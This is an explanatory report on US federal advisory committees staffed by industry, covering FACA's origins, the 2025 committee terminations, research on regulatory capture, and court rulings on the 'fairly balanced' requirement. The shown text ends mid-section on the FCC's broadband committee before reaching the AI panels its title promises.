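# Industry-staffed federal advisory committees on emerging technologies: their track record and what it means for AI panels

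## What federal advisory committees are and why industry sits on them

A federal advisory committee is a group that a federal agency, the president or Congress sets up or uses to get collective advice, and it includes people from outside government. It cannot make decisions. Such committees advise on drug approvals, organ transplants, trade negotiations, air pollution and telecommunications. Most operate under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires charters, balanced membership, open meetings and public records.

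The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016) counted 1,009 active committees in fiscal 2015, with 72,200 members and operating costs of more than $367 million. Those totals are a poor guide to industry's role. Half of the members were scientists who reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and only 133 committees listed national policy as their main function. About 14 percent of members were "representatives", who speak for an outside interest, which may be a union or consumer group rather than a company.

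A committee is industry-staffed when most of its voting members work for, own or formally represent companies in the sector it advises on. A technology is emerging when its effects and the rules for it are both still unsettled at the time the government asks for advice, so the people building it often know the most about it.

### From charter to response

The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the rules for federal advisory committees. The current rules, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), date from December 2025 and leave the sponsoring agency in control of most steps.

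Congress or the president can order an agency to create a committee. An agency head can also create one without such an order, but must consult GSA and state in writing that the committee is essential and that the government cannot get the advice elsewhere. GSA may comment, but the agency head decides. The agency then files a charter with Congress and several other offices. The charter sets out the committee's task, its cost, the official it will advise, the expertise its members need and whether it may have subcommittees. A committee may not meet until its charter is filed, and it ends after two years unless a statute sets a different term or the agency or the president renews it.

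The agency head picks the members, unless a statute or presidential order provides otherwise, and can usually remove them at will. The agency is supposed to consider which groups the advice might affect when it chooses members, and this duty has led to a good deal of litigation. Members who serve as special government employees are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, but those who serve as representatives are not.

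A federal employee known as the designated federal officer calls or approves every meeting, attends all of it and can adjourn it. The officer also approves the agenda, except on committees that advise the president. The agency must announce a meeting at least seven days ahead (fifteen was usual under the older rules). The public may attend unless the agency head closes the session on a ground listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act, such as classified material.

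Subcommittees and working groups do much of the drafting. GSA's rules exempt them from the open-meeting requirements as long as they report only to the parent committee. They lose the exemption if the parent committee adopts their work without deliberating on it, but that condition is hard to enforce. David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had brought at least ten lawsuits under FACA, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, that some working groups settle matters in secret and full committees then hold pro forma public meetings to approve the result.

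The committee controls only its finished report, and the agency must have procedures to keep the appointing official and special interests from improperly influencing it. Officials may then accept, reject or ignore the advice. Agencies don't have to respond, but when a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the president must send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

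### The terminations of 2025

Congress requires about half of all advisory committees, and agencies generally cannot close those on their own. The rest last only as long as the agency or the president wants them. On February 19, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy", which, as The Fulcrum reported, ended several named committees and told officials to look for more to close. In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, the government closed about 160 committees, roughly 15 percent of the total, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. Six of the closures came under President Biden. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* found that the agencies in charge had recommended keeping almost a third of the closed committees. The government had also created an average of 47 committees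 a year since 1997, while the Trump administration had created six by the time of the count.

Presidents had ordered committee cuts before. In 1993, President Clinton told agencies to close at least a third of the committees not required by law. Trump gave a similar order in his first term and, as AIP noted, tried to cap the total at 350.

More committees ended when their terms expired. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), an order issued on September 29, extended a list of presidential committees to September 30, 2027, including the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. Some committees not on the list lapsed on September 30, 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* lists fourteen closures on February 28 and four more on September 30. The department lost both business and scientific panels, including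 its Manufacturing Council, its Civil Nuclear Trade Advisory Committee, its Spectrum Management Advisory Committee and the Census Bureau's scientific advisers. It kept fifteen Industry Trade Advisory Committees, which cover sectors from steel to the digital economy.

By mid-2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the cuts, counted more than 750 committees across 51 agencies. Some of these have stopped meeting or have no members, so the count overstates how much advice agencies are getting. At the Department of Health and Human Services, open committee meetings fell from an average of 255 a year to 91 in 2025, according to a *Nature* analysis republished in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. White House spokesman Kush Desai responded that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during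 the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Business councils before 1972

Complaints about redundant committees helped produce FACA too. The other grievance behind it was the access that business enjoyed.

In the 1940s and 1950s, private industries began forming committees to influence federal policy, often uninvited. Attorney General Francis Biddle declared in 1944 that departments, not industries, were responsible for forming the committees that advised them. In 1955 the Justice Department set five standards for advisory committees. Each committee needed a basis in law or a formal finding that it was necessary. The government had to set the agenda, full-time officials had to call and chair the meetings, someone had to keep complete minutes, and only officials could decide what to do with the advice. A bill to turn these standards into law passed the House in 1957 but not the Senate.

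President Kennedy imposed similar rules by executive order in 1962. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Senate hearing record *Advisory Committees* (1970), defined an "industry advisory committee" as one made up mainly of members or representatives of a single industry or a group of related ones. It required a verbatim transcript of such a committee's meetings unless the agency head waived the requirement. Members had to reflect the range of companies in the industry by size, location and competitive position, but the order required no other kind of balance. Representative John Moss of California, whose subcommittee had pressed for the order, traced it to complaints about secret meetings, including those of the Business Advisory Council at the Commerce Department. He objected that it still gave the public no access. In 1968 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare told Moss that it had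 432 public advisory committees, of which seven regularly opened their meetings.

The Advisory Council on Federal Reports drew the sharpest criticism at the 1970 hearing. Under a 1942 law, an agency that wanted to ask ten or more people or firms the same questions needed clearance from the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office. Within a year, the bureau began developing business committees to advise it on this work, though the law did not provide for them. The committees were part of the council, which private groups funded. Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana pointed out that the council called itself the bureau's official business consultant but said it answered only to the business community.

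In the 1960s federal officials proposed a national inventory of the wastes that factories discharged into water. Panels of the council discussed the questionnaire in June 1964 and again in August 1968. William Rodgers, a law professor at the University of Washington, quoted their minutes to the Senate subcommittee. Members had argued that the states already had the information, that the survey would cost too much and that it would expose confidential data. They also worried that the figures might reach the news media or that the government might use them against companies in court. The bureau did not approve an inventory. In 1968 a House subcommittee called the delay of more than four years "disgraceful". The head of the federal water agency did not promise to go ahead until September 1970.

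The council may have held up the inventory, but it had no veto, because the power to refuse lay with the bureau's director. Rodgers could show that the council objected repeatedly and that no approval followed. That fits obstruction, but it would also fit a budget office that shared the members' worries about cost. Metcalf objected that the bureau gave one part of the public ready access without letting anyone else debate it, though he said he was not alleging wrongdoing. The council's chairman, Charles Stewart, declined to testify but sent written comments, in which he defended keeping the council for business alone.

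Rodgers had better evidence from the air pollution agency, where fourteen members from the smelting industry reviewed a federal study of smelter pollution. According to the minutes, they warned that the study should not suggest that control was "easy and economical thus endangering the industry". They also asked for a preface saying the report could not be used against the industry. The agency would not go that far, but one change in the study can be traced to the members' concerns. It used a code that prevented anyone from tying its data to a particular smelter in a legal proceeding.

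While Congress was looking into all this, President Nixon created another such body, the National Industrial Pollution Control Council. *Executive Order 11523* of April 9, 1970 (Nixon, 1970) reserved its seats for "representatives of business and industry". A critic in a newspaper that November (DigitalNC, 1970) counted 63 industry officials and said the administration had requested $475,000 for the council's operations, nearly a third of what the administration sought for the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw federal environmental policy.

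The council's members included the heads of General Motors, Ford, Exxon, Dow Chemical and DuPont, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *Corporate Polluters Inside US Delegation at UN Negotiations Over Fifty Years Ago*. Minutes that the center found show that a State Department official asked the council in October 1970 for agenda items for an international environmental committee. In its first report, in February 1971, the council favored voluntary action over enforceable controls and complained that environmental standards often rested on emotional appeals. The center concludes that the council shaped the American position at the 1972 United Nations environment conference. The minutes show that the council had access to officials, but the center's evidence of influence is mainly that the outcome suited industry, and the administration might have wanted that outcome anyway.

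### What Congress required and what it left out

Congress held hearings in 1970 and 1971, when one senator put the number of advisory committees above 2,600, and FACA became law on October 6, 1972. The law adopted much of what the Justice Department had asked for in 1955: a defined purpose, a federal officer at every meeting, detailed minutes and a purely advisory role. It also required public notice, open meetings and public records, and gave committees a two-year life. It addressed the business councils mainly by requiring that a committee's membership be "fairly balanced" in both its members' views and the work the committee had to do.

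Metcalf's 1970 bill, which covered only the budget office's committees, would have reserved at least a third of the seats for consumer representatives on any committee with business members. FACA set no quotas and did not define balance. Gage (1977), in *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, asked whether a committee had to divide its seats evenly among interests or whether one dissenting member was enough, and found that agencies generally considered geography, race and sex instead. The National Petroleum Council, which advised the Interior Department, considered itself balanced because most major oil companies were members. Under pressure, it added a few consumer and environmental members.

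FACA also has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. A separate criminal statute covers members who count as government employees but not those who sit as representatives. Under FACA, special interests should not "inappropriately" influence a committee, but Gage found no provision for enforcing this and no mention of conflict-of-interest statements. FACA sets no penalties, GSA cannot compel an agency to report its data, and anyone who thinks an agency has broken the law has to sue, which can take years.

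### The arguments over industry seats

Supporters of industry seats argue first that companies know how their products and plants work, and that agencies often do not. Bloomberg Government's reporters described advisory panels as offering "practical guidance on how industries actually operate". One of the committees closed in 2025, which the Transportation Department had asked to keep, had brought together companies that sell lithium-ion batteries and manufacturers of the aircraft that carry them. Vladeck, despite his lawsuits, agreed that government needs a way to tap the expertise of industry, academics and consumers.

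Another argument is that companies will more readily comply with a policy they helped to make. In Nixon's *Remarks to the National Industrial Pollution Control Council and Subcouncils*, the official who introduced the president told him that the members' work proved business could clean up pollution "on its own and largely through voluntary action". As evidence he cited more than a hundred subcouncil meetings, which show that the members were diligent but not that they reduced pollution. Keith Rizzardi, a law professor who once chaired a federal panel, told Bloomberg Government, more modestly, that a public process aimed at consensus produces policies that can survive a court challenge. His argument depends on openness and a mix of views, so it offers little support for a committee that has neither.

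Opponents answer that advice from interested parties tends to serve those parties. Metcalf said in 1971 that officials who hear from special interests "may not make tempered judgments" when the other side does not know about the meeting and so cannot rebut them. Moss objected to the lack of accountability, and said that advisory groups too often "seize the role of the governing without assuming the attendant responsibilities". Gage thought the problem extended beyond company employees, since an academic with industry grants might reach conclusions the industry disliked and still be careful not to endanger the funding. She wanted conflicts disclosed, so that agencies could see what they were balancing, but did not think it necessary to forbid them.

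The strongest of these arguments is that industry has knowledge the government lacks, but the water inventory shows a weakness in that argument. Companies knew what they were discharging, and the government could have learned it from the survey, but industry's advisers recommended against it. An adviser's expertise helps the government only if the adviser shares it, and companies have the least reason to share facts that might lead to regulation.

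Supporters and critics of industry's role could judge the same committee work very differently. In May 1968 the trade magazine *Industrial Water Engineering* wrote that the federal water agency needed industry's help. It praised detergent makers for turning an "ill-conceived plan" to replace phosphates into a research program on eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae that chokes lakes. About a year and a half later, Representative Henry Reuss reviewed the work of the joint industry-government task force and found little more than an agreement to develop a provisional laboratory test for algae. "The mountain has labored and brought forth a mouse," he said. Deciding who was right would require evidence that neither offered, starting with what scientists who had no stake in detergents thought of phosphates at the time.

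## How to tell whether advice served the public

*Industrial Water Engineering* and Representative Reuss disagreed about the detergent makers partly because they applied different tests. A fuller judgment of any committee's advice takes four questions:

1. Did the advice depart from what the members' companies wanted?
2. Did experts with no stake in the matter agree with it at the time?
3. Did the government act on it?
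4. How did it turn out?

Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for advice that would cost the members' own companies money. Advice that benefits those companies may still serve the public, since airlines and passengers, for example, both want safe planes. When companies got what they wanted, other evidence is needed to judge whether the advice was good or bad.

Independent experts can supply some of it. Their opinion should date from the time of the advice, since it is unfair to blame a committee for missing what nobody yet knew. But experts can all make the same mistake, and Gage's warning about academics with industry grants applies to them too.

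Government action matters because if officials ignore a committee, what happens next is weak evidence of whether its advice was good. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the advice was good either. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration announced that it was adopting 26 of 28 recommendations from its aviation security committee. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) cites this as a case of a committee giving an agency a ready-made policy. The acceptance rate would have been just as high if the committee had recommended what the agency already planned to do.

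Results are the hardest part of the test to attribute to anyone, because a sensible recommendation can fail through bad luck and a self-serving one can turn out to be harmless. Results still belong in the test, especially for a new technology, where independent experts have little experience to go on and may approve of something that later fails.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency asks a committee on delivery drones whether every drone should carry a radio beacon that warns nearby aircraft. Nine of the twelve members work for drone companies. The committee recommends requiring beacons with a range of one mile.

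Most of the members work for large companies that already fit one-mile beacons, so the rule they voted for would mainly burden smaller competitors, even though it appears to raise the members' own costs. A longer range would have forced the large companies to replace their equipment. The advice therefore followed the wishes of large companies over those of small ones.

University engineers with no industry funding had published tests that year. They agreed with the committee that drones needed beacons, but found that pilots needed three miles' warning. The agency later required one mile. Its earlier draft had required three, so the committee probably changed the policy on the one point where the engineers disagreed with it. Collisions fell by half over the next three years, although the agency had also banned drones near airports.

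The committee was probably right about beacons and self-serving about their range. Its vote looked public-spirited and the collision figures looked like a success, but neither showed that a three-mile rule might have prevented more collisions.

### Why the record is hard to read

Real cases rarely come with an earlier draft and a timely set of independent tests. The published cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists and campaigners investigate committees they suspect, and hardly anyone writes about a panel that gave dull, correct advice. The Center for Public Integrity's *Shadow Government* described one panel of 40 to 50 members, drawn largely from weapons makers and their lobbyists and lawyers, that had dropped its one or two seats for scholars and think-tank analysts in 2006. *Twisted Advice* (Stade, 2009), a report for the health-advocacy group Center for Science in the Public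 Interest, says in its subtitle that federal advisory committees "are Broken". Such investigations can be right about every committee they examine and still not show how common the problem is.

Surveying committee members has the opposite bias. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 900 randomly chosen committee members and got 607 usable replies. About 90 percent agreed that their committee was fairly balanced. But agencies had picked these members, and the survey left out anyone who had been excluded for their views. The answers about officials' conduct are more useful, because members had less reason to flatter themselves. Among those who did not serve on grant-review panels, 13 percent said an official had asked their committee for advice based on inadequate data or analysis. Among all respondents, 4 percent said an official had asked for advice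 that went against the committee's consensus.

Agencies can also choose committees whose answer they expect. If an agency head has already settled on a policy, a friendly panel can help justify it in court and in public. The advice and the policy will then match even though the advice changed nothing. *Seeking Experts*, a University of Virginia dissertation that drew largely on the Food and Drug Administration, argues, however, that agencies turn to committees when they are very uncertain about what to do. A committee may also give a new administration no reason to change course. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, President George W. Bush's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked an advisory committee to review the science behind a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which the Clinton administration had favored. The committee backed the agency's career staff,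 and Whitman adopted the stricter limit.

Even when an agency consults a committee in good faith, we can't see what advice different members would have given. Researchers usually don't know who else the agency could have appointed. *The Role of Advisory Committees in Bureaucratic Oversight* (Miller, Curry and Kennedy 2021) could compare members with the whole pool only because it studied an unusual committee, which advises the attorney general and draws all its members from the U.S. attorneys. Researchers have also used votes on drug panels to compare members who have ties to a company with members who don't, but many committees issue a single agreed report.

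These gaps have weakened much of the research on capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that scholars have struggled to show that capture exists, let alone how far it goes, and that several generations of studies mostly found correlations between government decisions and what an industry wanted. The conclusion of the Tobin Project book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* says that simple correlations and selective use of history are no longer good enough. It also describes capture as a matter of degree and expresses doubt that a fully captured regulator has ever existed.

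### Which way members lean

To avoid relying on hand-picked scandals, law professors Feinstein and Hemel drew 2,500 names at random from the 334,248 people who had served on committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017, leaving out grant reviewers. They then looked for each person in a database that scores campaign donors from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative) based on whom they give money to, and found scores for 1,081 of them.

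Members leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Moving from a president with Barack Obama's politics to one with George W. Bush's shifted a new appointee's expected score by about 0.6 points. That is roughly the distance between Senator Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, and Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The politics of Congress had no clear effect, even on committees that Congress created.

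Presidents have evidently appointed people who agree with them despite FACA's balance requirement. But a donation score doesn't measure financial stakes, so a committee could be evenly split by party even if every member worked for the same company. For example, two telephone executives who give to opposite parties will score far apart, though they may want the same thing from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

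The scores also exclude 57 percent of the sample, because each score required at least two recorded contributions. Coverage ranged from 22 percent of advisers at the Transportation Department to 71 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The results therefore describe advisers on finance much better than advisers on aviation or railways.

In the same study, Feinstein and Hemel tested when agencies use committees. They used a survey from 2007 and 2008 to rate how liberal or conservative each department's career staff were, then compared those ratings with the policy committees at sixteen departments over the 21 years. Departments with liberal staff created 0.33 more policy committees a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat, against an average of 1.4, and held 14.4 more committee meetings a year, against an average of 24.1. Departments with conservative staff held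 6.8 fewer meetings a year under a Republican, but the difference in new committees was too small to distinguish from chance. Pressure from Congress, bad publicity and tight budgets explained little of the variation.

Feinstein and Hemel conclude that political appointees use committees to counter career staff who disagree with them. The evidence is a correlation, and it uses staff opinion measured at one point in time to represent two decades, but it gives some support to the worry that officials convene panels to get an answer they expect. Appointees do not always prevail, however. In two of the four cases that Feinstein and Hemel studied closely, a committee helped appointees overcome their staff. In another, officials at the immigration enforcement agency thwarted a committee that the Obama administration had set up on family detention centers. These findings do not measure industry's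 influence, since an administration can counter its staff with professors as easily as with executives.

### Who gets a seat

In 2001, the political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright studied people who had applied to serve on an EPA advisory committee. Applicants were more likely to get a seat if interest groups that were actively lobbying Congress had endorsed them, according to Lee and You's summary in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking*. The list of applicants is a strength of the study because it allows a comparison between people who got seats and people who did not.

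The meaning of the result is less clear. Balla and Wright thought it meant that the government gets good information about what private interests truly want. Domhoff, in *The Corporate Community, Nonprofit Organizations, and Federal Advisory Committees*, a skeptical review of this research, replied, "Well, that's one way of putting it, I guess." The finding shows that organized groups can help fill seats at one agency, but not that companies do this better than other groups. The endorsed applicants may simply have been better qualified, and the finding does not cover the advice they gave as members.

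### Closed meetings

Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for signs of improper influence in how committees operate by comparing how many members came from interest groups, who had authorized the committee, and whether it met behind closed doors. By Domhoff's account, 18 percent of all members from 1997 through 2000 came from companies or trade associations and 58 percent from universities and research institutes, and the two groups served on very different committees. The strongest signs of improper influence were in committees that Congress and an agency had created jointly, especially some at the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce.

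That pattern would fit capture, because a group seeking a favor has reason to prefer meeting without rivals or reporters present. But a closed meeting is weak evidence of a bad purpose. Agencies also close meetings to protect trade secrets and personal information, and in the General Accounting Office's survey, 64 percent of grant reviewers said their panels always met in private. Karty did not test whether the closed committees gave worse advice. *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (Karty 2001), the thesis behind the article, reports results that only "weakly" predict that jointly created committees are the most vulnerable.

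He also cautioned that his findings might be peculiar to a six-year period in which the number of closed meetings had tripled. But closed meetings remained common later, and the Congressional Research Service found that agencies closed 71.1 percent of committee meetings in fiscal 2014, the highest share in the ten years it examined, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015).

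Karty also used survey data in his thesis to study committees' effectiveness, and found that balanced membership strongly increased it, while openness reduced it somewhat. His explanation is that officials discount information from people with an obvious interest in the answer, and take it more seriously when it comes from a balanced group. If so, adding critics to an industry committee would help the industry members too, at least when what those members say is true. However, an effective committee doesn't necessarily benefit the public, because it can be very effective at promoting a poor policy.

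### What companies gain from seats

Large companies have often valued seats on federal advisory committees. Domhoff cites a study of 200 of the largest American firms, 72 percent of which had an executive on at least one federal committee in 1973, soon after FACA took effect. By 1977 the figure had fallen to 47.5 percent. The researchers suggested that the new publicity had put executives off, but a fall in the number of suitable committees could also explain the drop. He also describes a study that mapped the ties among companies, nonprofit groups and federal committees in 1998. Two telecommunications committees were among the fifteen most central organizations in the network: the FCC's Network Reliability and Interoperability Council and the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. Domhoff infers that such committees matter a good deal in the wider system of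 power. But the map shows only which organizations were connected, and he acknowledges that finding out what members did on the committees would take case studies.

There is little evidence that organizations actually benefit from having a representative on a committee. Haymore (2016), in *Information and influence*, combined interviews with several years of data and found a link between having a representative on a committee and receiving policy-related grants from the agencies concerned. He argues that members shape an agency's decisions by shaping the information it receives. But an agency might instead give both seats and grants to organizations it already trusts, in which case the seat would not have caused the grant.

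The best measurements concern a different kind of access, White House meetings. *All the President's Friends* used visitor logs from 2009 through 2015 to identify meetings between senior officials and top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US stock index. After the meetings, the companies' shares rose more than market movements would predict. There was also evidence that the companies received more government contracts and were more likely to get regulatory relief, which the study judged by the tone of news coverage. Executives might get meetings when their companies are already doing well, so the study also examined the 2016 election, which suddenly reduced the value of ties to the Obama administration. Companies with such ties did significantly worse on the stock market after the result.

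That makes it more plausible that access itself has value. But a committee has a charter, keeps minutes and includes competitors, so a seat on one could well benefit a company less than a private meeting with a senior official. A gain for the company is also not necessarily a loss for the public, because a contract may go to the best supplier and a regulation may deserve to be relaxed.

Counting seats can also understate a company's influence, because a company may give up its committee seat after finding a better way to reach the government. Lee and You traced the careers of officials at the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative from 1997 to 2017 and identified the companies they had worked for. When a former employee joined the office, the company participated less in its advisory committees and spent less on lobbying. The drop was larger when the official had a law degree or a higher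 starting salary. Lee and You argue that a company has less need to explain its business to the government once someone who already understands it works there. They did not measure whether these companies got better trade policies, and some may have cut back because they had lost the person who handled their trade work.

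## How seats are filled and what "fairly balanced" has required

FACA does not set a procedure for appointing members. A statute, an executive order or an agency's own guidance may set one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

Congress sometimes assigns the seats itself. When it gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, it created a committee with nine voting members: seven health professionals, one government employee and one member of the public. Tobacco manufacturers and growers got three nonvoting seats. Walters (2012) recounts in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the parent company of Philip Morris USA objected that four voting members had ties to drug companies and to people suing the tobacco industry. Two other tobacco companies later sued, basing part of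 their case on the balance rule.

When an agency creates a committee on its own authority, it first submits its case to GSA, including its criteria for choosing members. The agency then invites nominations. GSA's current rules in the eCFR call only for agencies to "conduct broad outreach", while the previous version called for a variety of methods to reach the groups likely to hold the relevant views. Staff or a steering committee may screen the candidates, but the rules don't require the agency head to choose anyone found through this outreach.

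Until December 2025, when GSA dropped the requirement, an agency also had to send it a membership balance plan whenever the agency created or renewed one of these committees. The plan described the expertise the agency wanted, how it would look for candidates and who would judge the balance. GSA's rules also state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

Removing members is simpler than appointing them, as the 2025 changes to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) showed. The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Filling a seat on it used to take about two years, according to *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), by the health-policy center Georgetown CCF. Officials contacted professional organizations and collected applications and letters of recommendation, and a steering committee reviewed the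 candidates in depth. On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, and he named the first replacements two days later. His whole search appears to have taken less than four months, and he did not announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### Why courts rarely enforce the rule

People who think a committee is unbalanced can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. But the act bars courts from reviewing decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, and judges apply that bar when a statute gives them no meaningful standard. Judges have disagreed for decades about whether "fairly balanced" is a meaningful standard.

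The leading case, from 1989, concerned the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods, which advised the Agriculture Department on food safety. Six of its 18 members worked for food companies and six for federal agencies. The others were two academics, two researchers from private firms and two state officials, one of whom worked in consumer services. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the committee had too many members with industry ties and no consumer representative with expertise in public health. Public Citizen lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where each of the three judges took a different view of the "fairly balanced" requirement.

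Judge Silberman thought courts should not review a committee's balance at all. The possible points of view on any issue are "virtually infinite", he wrote, so deciding which ones to balance is a political judgment. He used Public Citizen's request as an example, arguing that people called consumer representatives usually favor more regulation, but an opponent of regulation may also have a theory about what is good for consumers.

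Judge Friedman would have given courts a small role, letting a challenge proceed only if industry was the sole group on the committee. He thought a committee doing highly technical work could be balanced without consumer advocates. Judge Edwards, dissenting in part, noted that courts normally presume they can review agency actions and saw no reason to drop that presumption because a standard was imprecise.

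Silberman was right that no formula can produce a balanced committee, but Friedman's test would at least catch the easiest case, a committee made up only of industry members. Yet in 1983 the same court had already rejected a challenge to such a committee, the executive committee of President Reagan's survey of government costs, whose members, Walters notes, all came from industry. The president had wanted business leaders' advice on managing large organizations, so the court saw no imbalance. On that reasoning, a government that wants only business advice can define the committee's job as providing it.

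The 1989 opinions left the law unsettled, but trial judges in Washington have regularly followed Silberman. In a 1994 case, the judge ruled that the court could not review a committee's balance, even though Congress had required the committee to include at least one attorney, one ethicist, one practicing physician and one theologian, and had set a minimum and maximum share for scientists.

Other appeals courts have been more willing to hear these cases, though not to rule for challengers. In *Cargill v. United States* (1999), companies challenged the board of scientists reviewing a federal study of diesel exhaust in mines because they worried the study would lead to needlessly strict regulation. The Fifth Circuit held that it could review both whether members had the skills for the job and whether their views were balanced, but it deferred to the agency on both. The judges called the board's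 task "politically neutral and technocratic" and saw no need for mine managers on it. Walters objects that the study had direct implications for how the government would regulate mines.

The consumer group that wanted a seat in the food case lost, and so did the industry challengers in *Cargill*. Judicial deference therefore protects whichever members the agency has chosen, and it favors companies only when the agency's choices do.

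Challengers have a better chance when the government has put specific requirements in writing. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit agreed to review the balance of three councils that advised on public lands. The Interior Department's regulations divided interests into three groups, with ranchers and energy companies in one and environmentalists in another, and offered three models for balancing them.

### The trade advisory committees

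Courts in one region can even reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of committee. The industry trade advisory committees, fifteen of which remained after the closures of 2025, advise American negotiators on their objectives and bargaining positions before the government enters a trade agreement. Members also see confidential trade information. The Commerce Department has described the system as a way to "ensure industry has a voice" in trade policy.

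In November 1999 a federal judge in Washington State ordered the U.S. Trade Representative to make a good-faith effort to speed up the appointment of at least one environmental representative to each of the committees on forest products. The ruling was a victory for the challengers, but a single member could easily be outvoted.

Public-health groups later sought a similar result for six other committees, on subjects including consumer goods, information technology and finance. They asked the Trade Representative to add a public-health member to each and never got a reply. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Washington State, ruled against them. The Trade Act requires the committees to represent industry, labor, agricultural or service interests "insofar as is practicable". Judge Smith (2008), in *Cpath v. Office of US Trade*, wrote for the court that neither this law nor FACA gave judges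 a way to tell whether adding a public-health member was practicable or would produce the proper balance.

Smith ruled only that a court could not decide under these statutes whether the committees were balanced, and he left open whether a court could do so under others. Another part of the Trade Act offers some support for the result. Congress expressly required environmental and consumer representatives on a separate committee of up to 45 people, but not on the industry committees. That suggests the law permitted the industry committees' membership, but Smith said judges could not decide that question.

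### The vaccine committee ruling

Challengers won a much larger victory on March 16, 2026, in a suit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups over Kennedy's vaccine panel. Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts found that the groups were likely to prove a violation of the balance rule. Only six of the fifteen members then serving appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy blocked thirteen appointments and suspended the votes the new panel had taken.

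He relied heavily on the government's own documents. The committee's charter and its balance plan both called for expertise in vaccines or closely related fields, and the plan described a selection process that Kennedy had not followed. The challengers would have had a harder case if the agency had written less down. Charters must still state what expertise members need, but the end of mandatory balance plans will leave future challengers with less to cite.

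The Justice Department's lawyers complained that one judge, Murphy, had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*), but the government appealed only the part of his order that blocked the appointments. At a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the First Circuit, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointments. By then the panel had canceled two meetings for lack of members (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*), and enforcing the balance rule had left the country without a working vaccine committee for more than six months.

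The ruling is preliminary, and it would be hard to use against an industry-staffed committee. Murphy's main objection was that members lacked expertise, and company engineers and executives usually have that expertise. Someone challenging an industry panel would have to show that its members' views were too similar, which is the judgment courts have been least willing to make.

### Walters's alternative

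Walters, who was a law student when he wrote his article, thinks the problem starts when judges treat balance as a matter of how many delegates each interest has. They must then decide whose interest is direct enough to deserve a seat and how many seats are enough, and he thinks they have no good way to do either. He also warns that this approach rewards secrecy, because an agency that spells out a committee's purpose and the interests it should include is easier to sue.

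Walters proposes that courts examine a committee's discussions instead of its membership. FACA requires balance in "the points of view represented", and "represent" can mean to present a view as well as to act as its delegate. On this reading, a committee made up entirely of people like the consumer advocate Ralph Nader could be balanced if its members considered and presented a fair range of opinion. A judge would read the record to see whether the committee had discussed the relevant viewpoints. Courts review other agency decisions in a similar way, so Walters thinks they could no longer say that they had no standard to apply.

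This would spare judges from allotting seats and give committees a reason to answer their critics. It would not fully resolve Silberman's objection, because judges would still have to decide which viewpoints were relevant, but they could sensibly start with the objections people had raised.

A greater weakness is that a committee can describe an opposing view without having the facts that support it. The companies that resisted the water survey in the 1960s could have summarized the case for it while withholding their discharge figures. An industry committee with good drafters might satisfy a court by adding a few pages on objections it had never seriously considered. Much of the real discussion may also take place in working groups, where the balance rule does not apply either. When GSA rewrote its eCFR rules in 2001, it concluded that it had no legal basis for applying any of FACA's requirements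 to working groups.

### The Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee

These gaps mattered in 2017, when FCC chairman Ajit Pai created a committee to recommend ways to expand high-speed internet faster. Companies were preparing to build 5G wireless networks, which would need millions of small antennas and poles, many of them on city property. The companies wanted the FCC to make cities issue permits faster and charge lower fees. Pai had promised that the committee would balance "the legitimate interests of municipalities" against the public's demand for better and cheaper service.

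The Center for Public Integrity (2017) obtained the nomination records. Of the 64 city and state officials nominated, the FCC initially chose San Jose mayor Sam Liccardo and Kelleigh Cole of the Utah governor's office. Pai later added Andy Huckaba, a city council member from Lenexa, Kansas, which gave state and local government three of the thirty seats.

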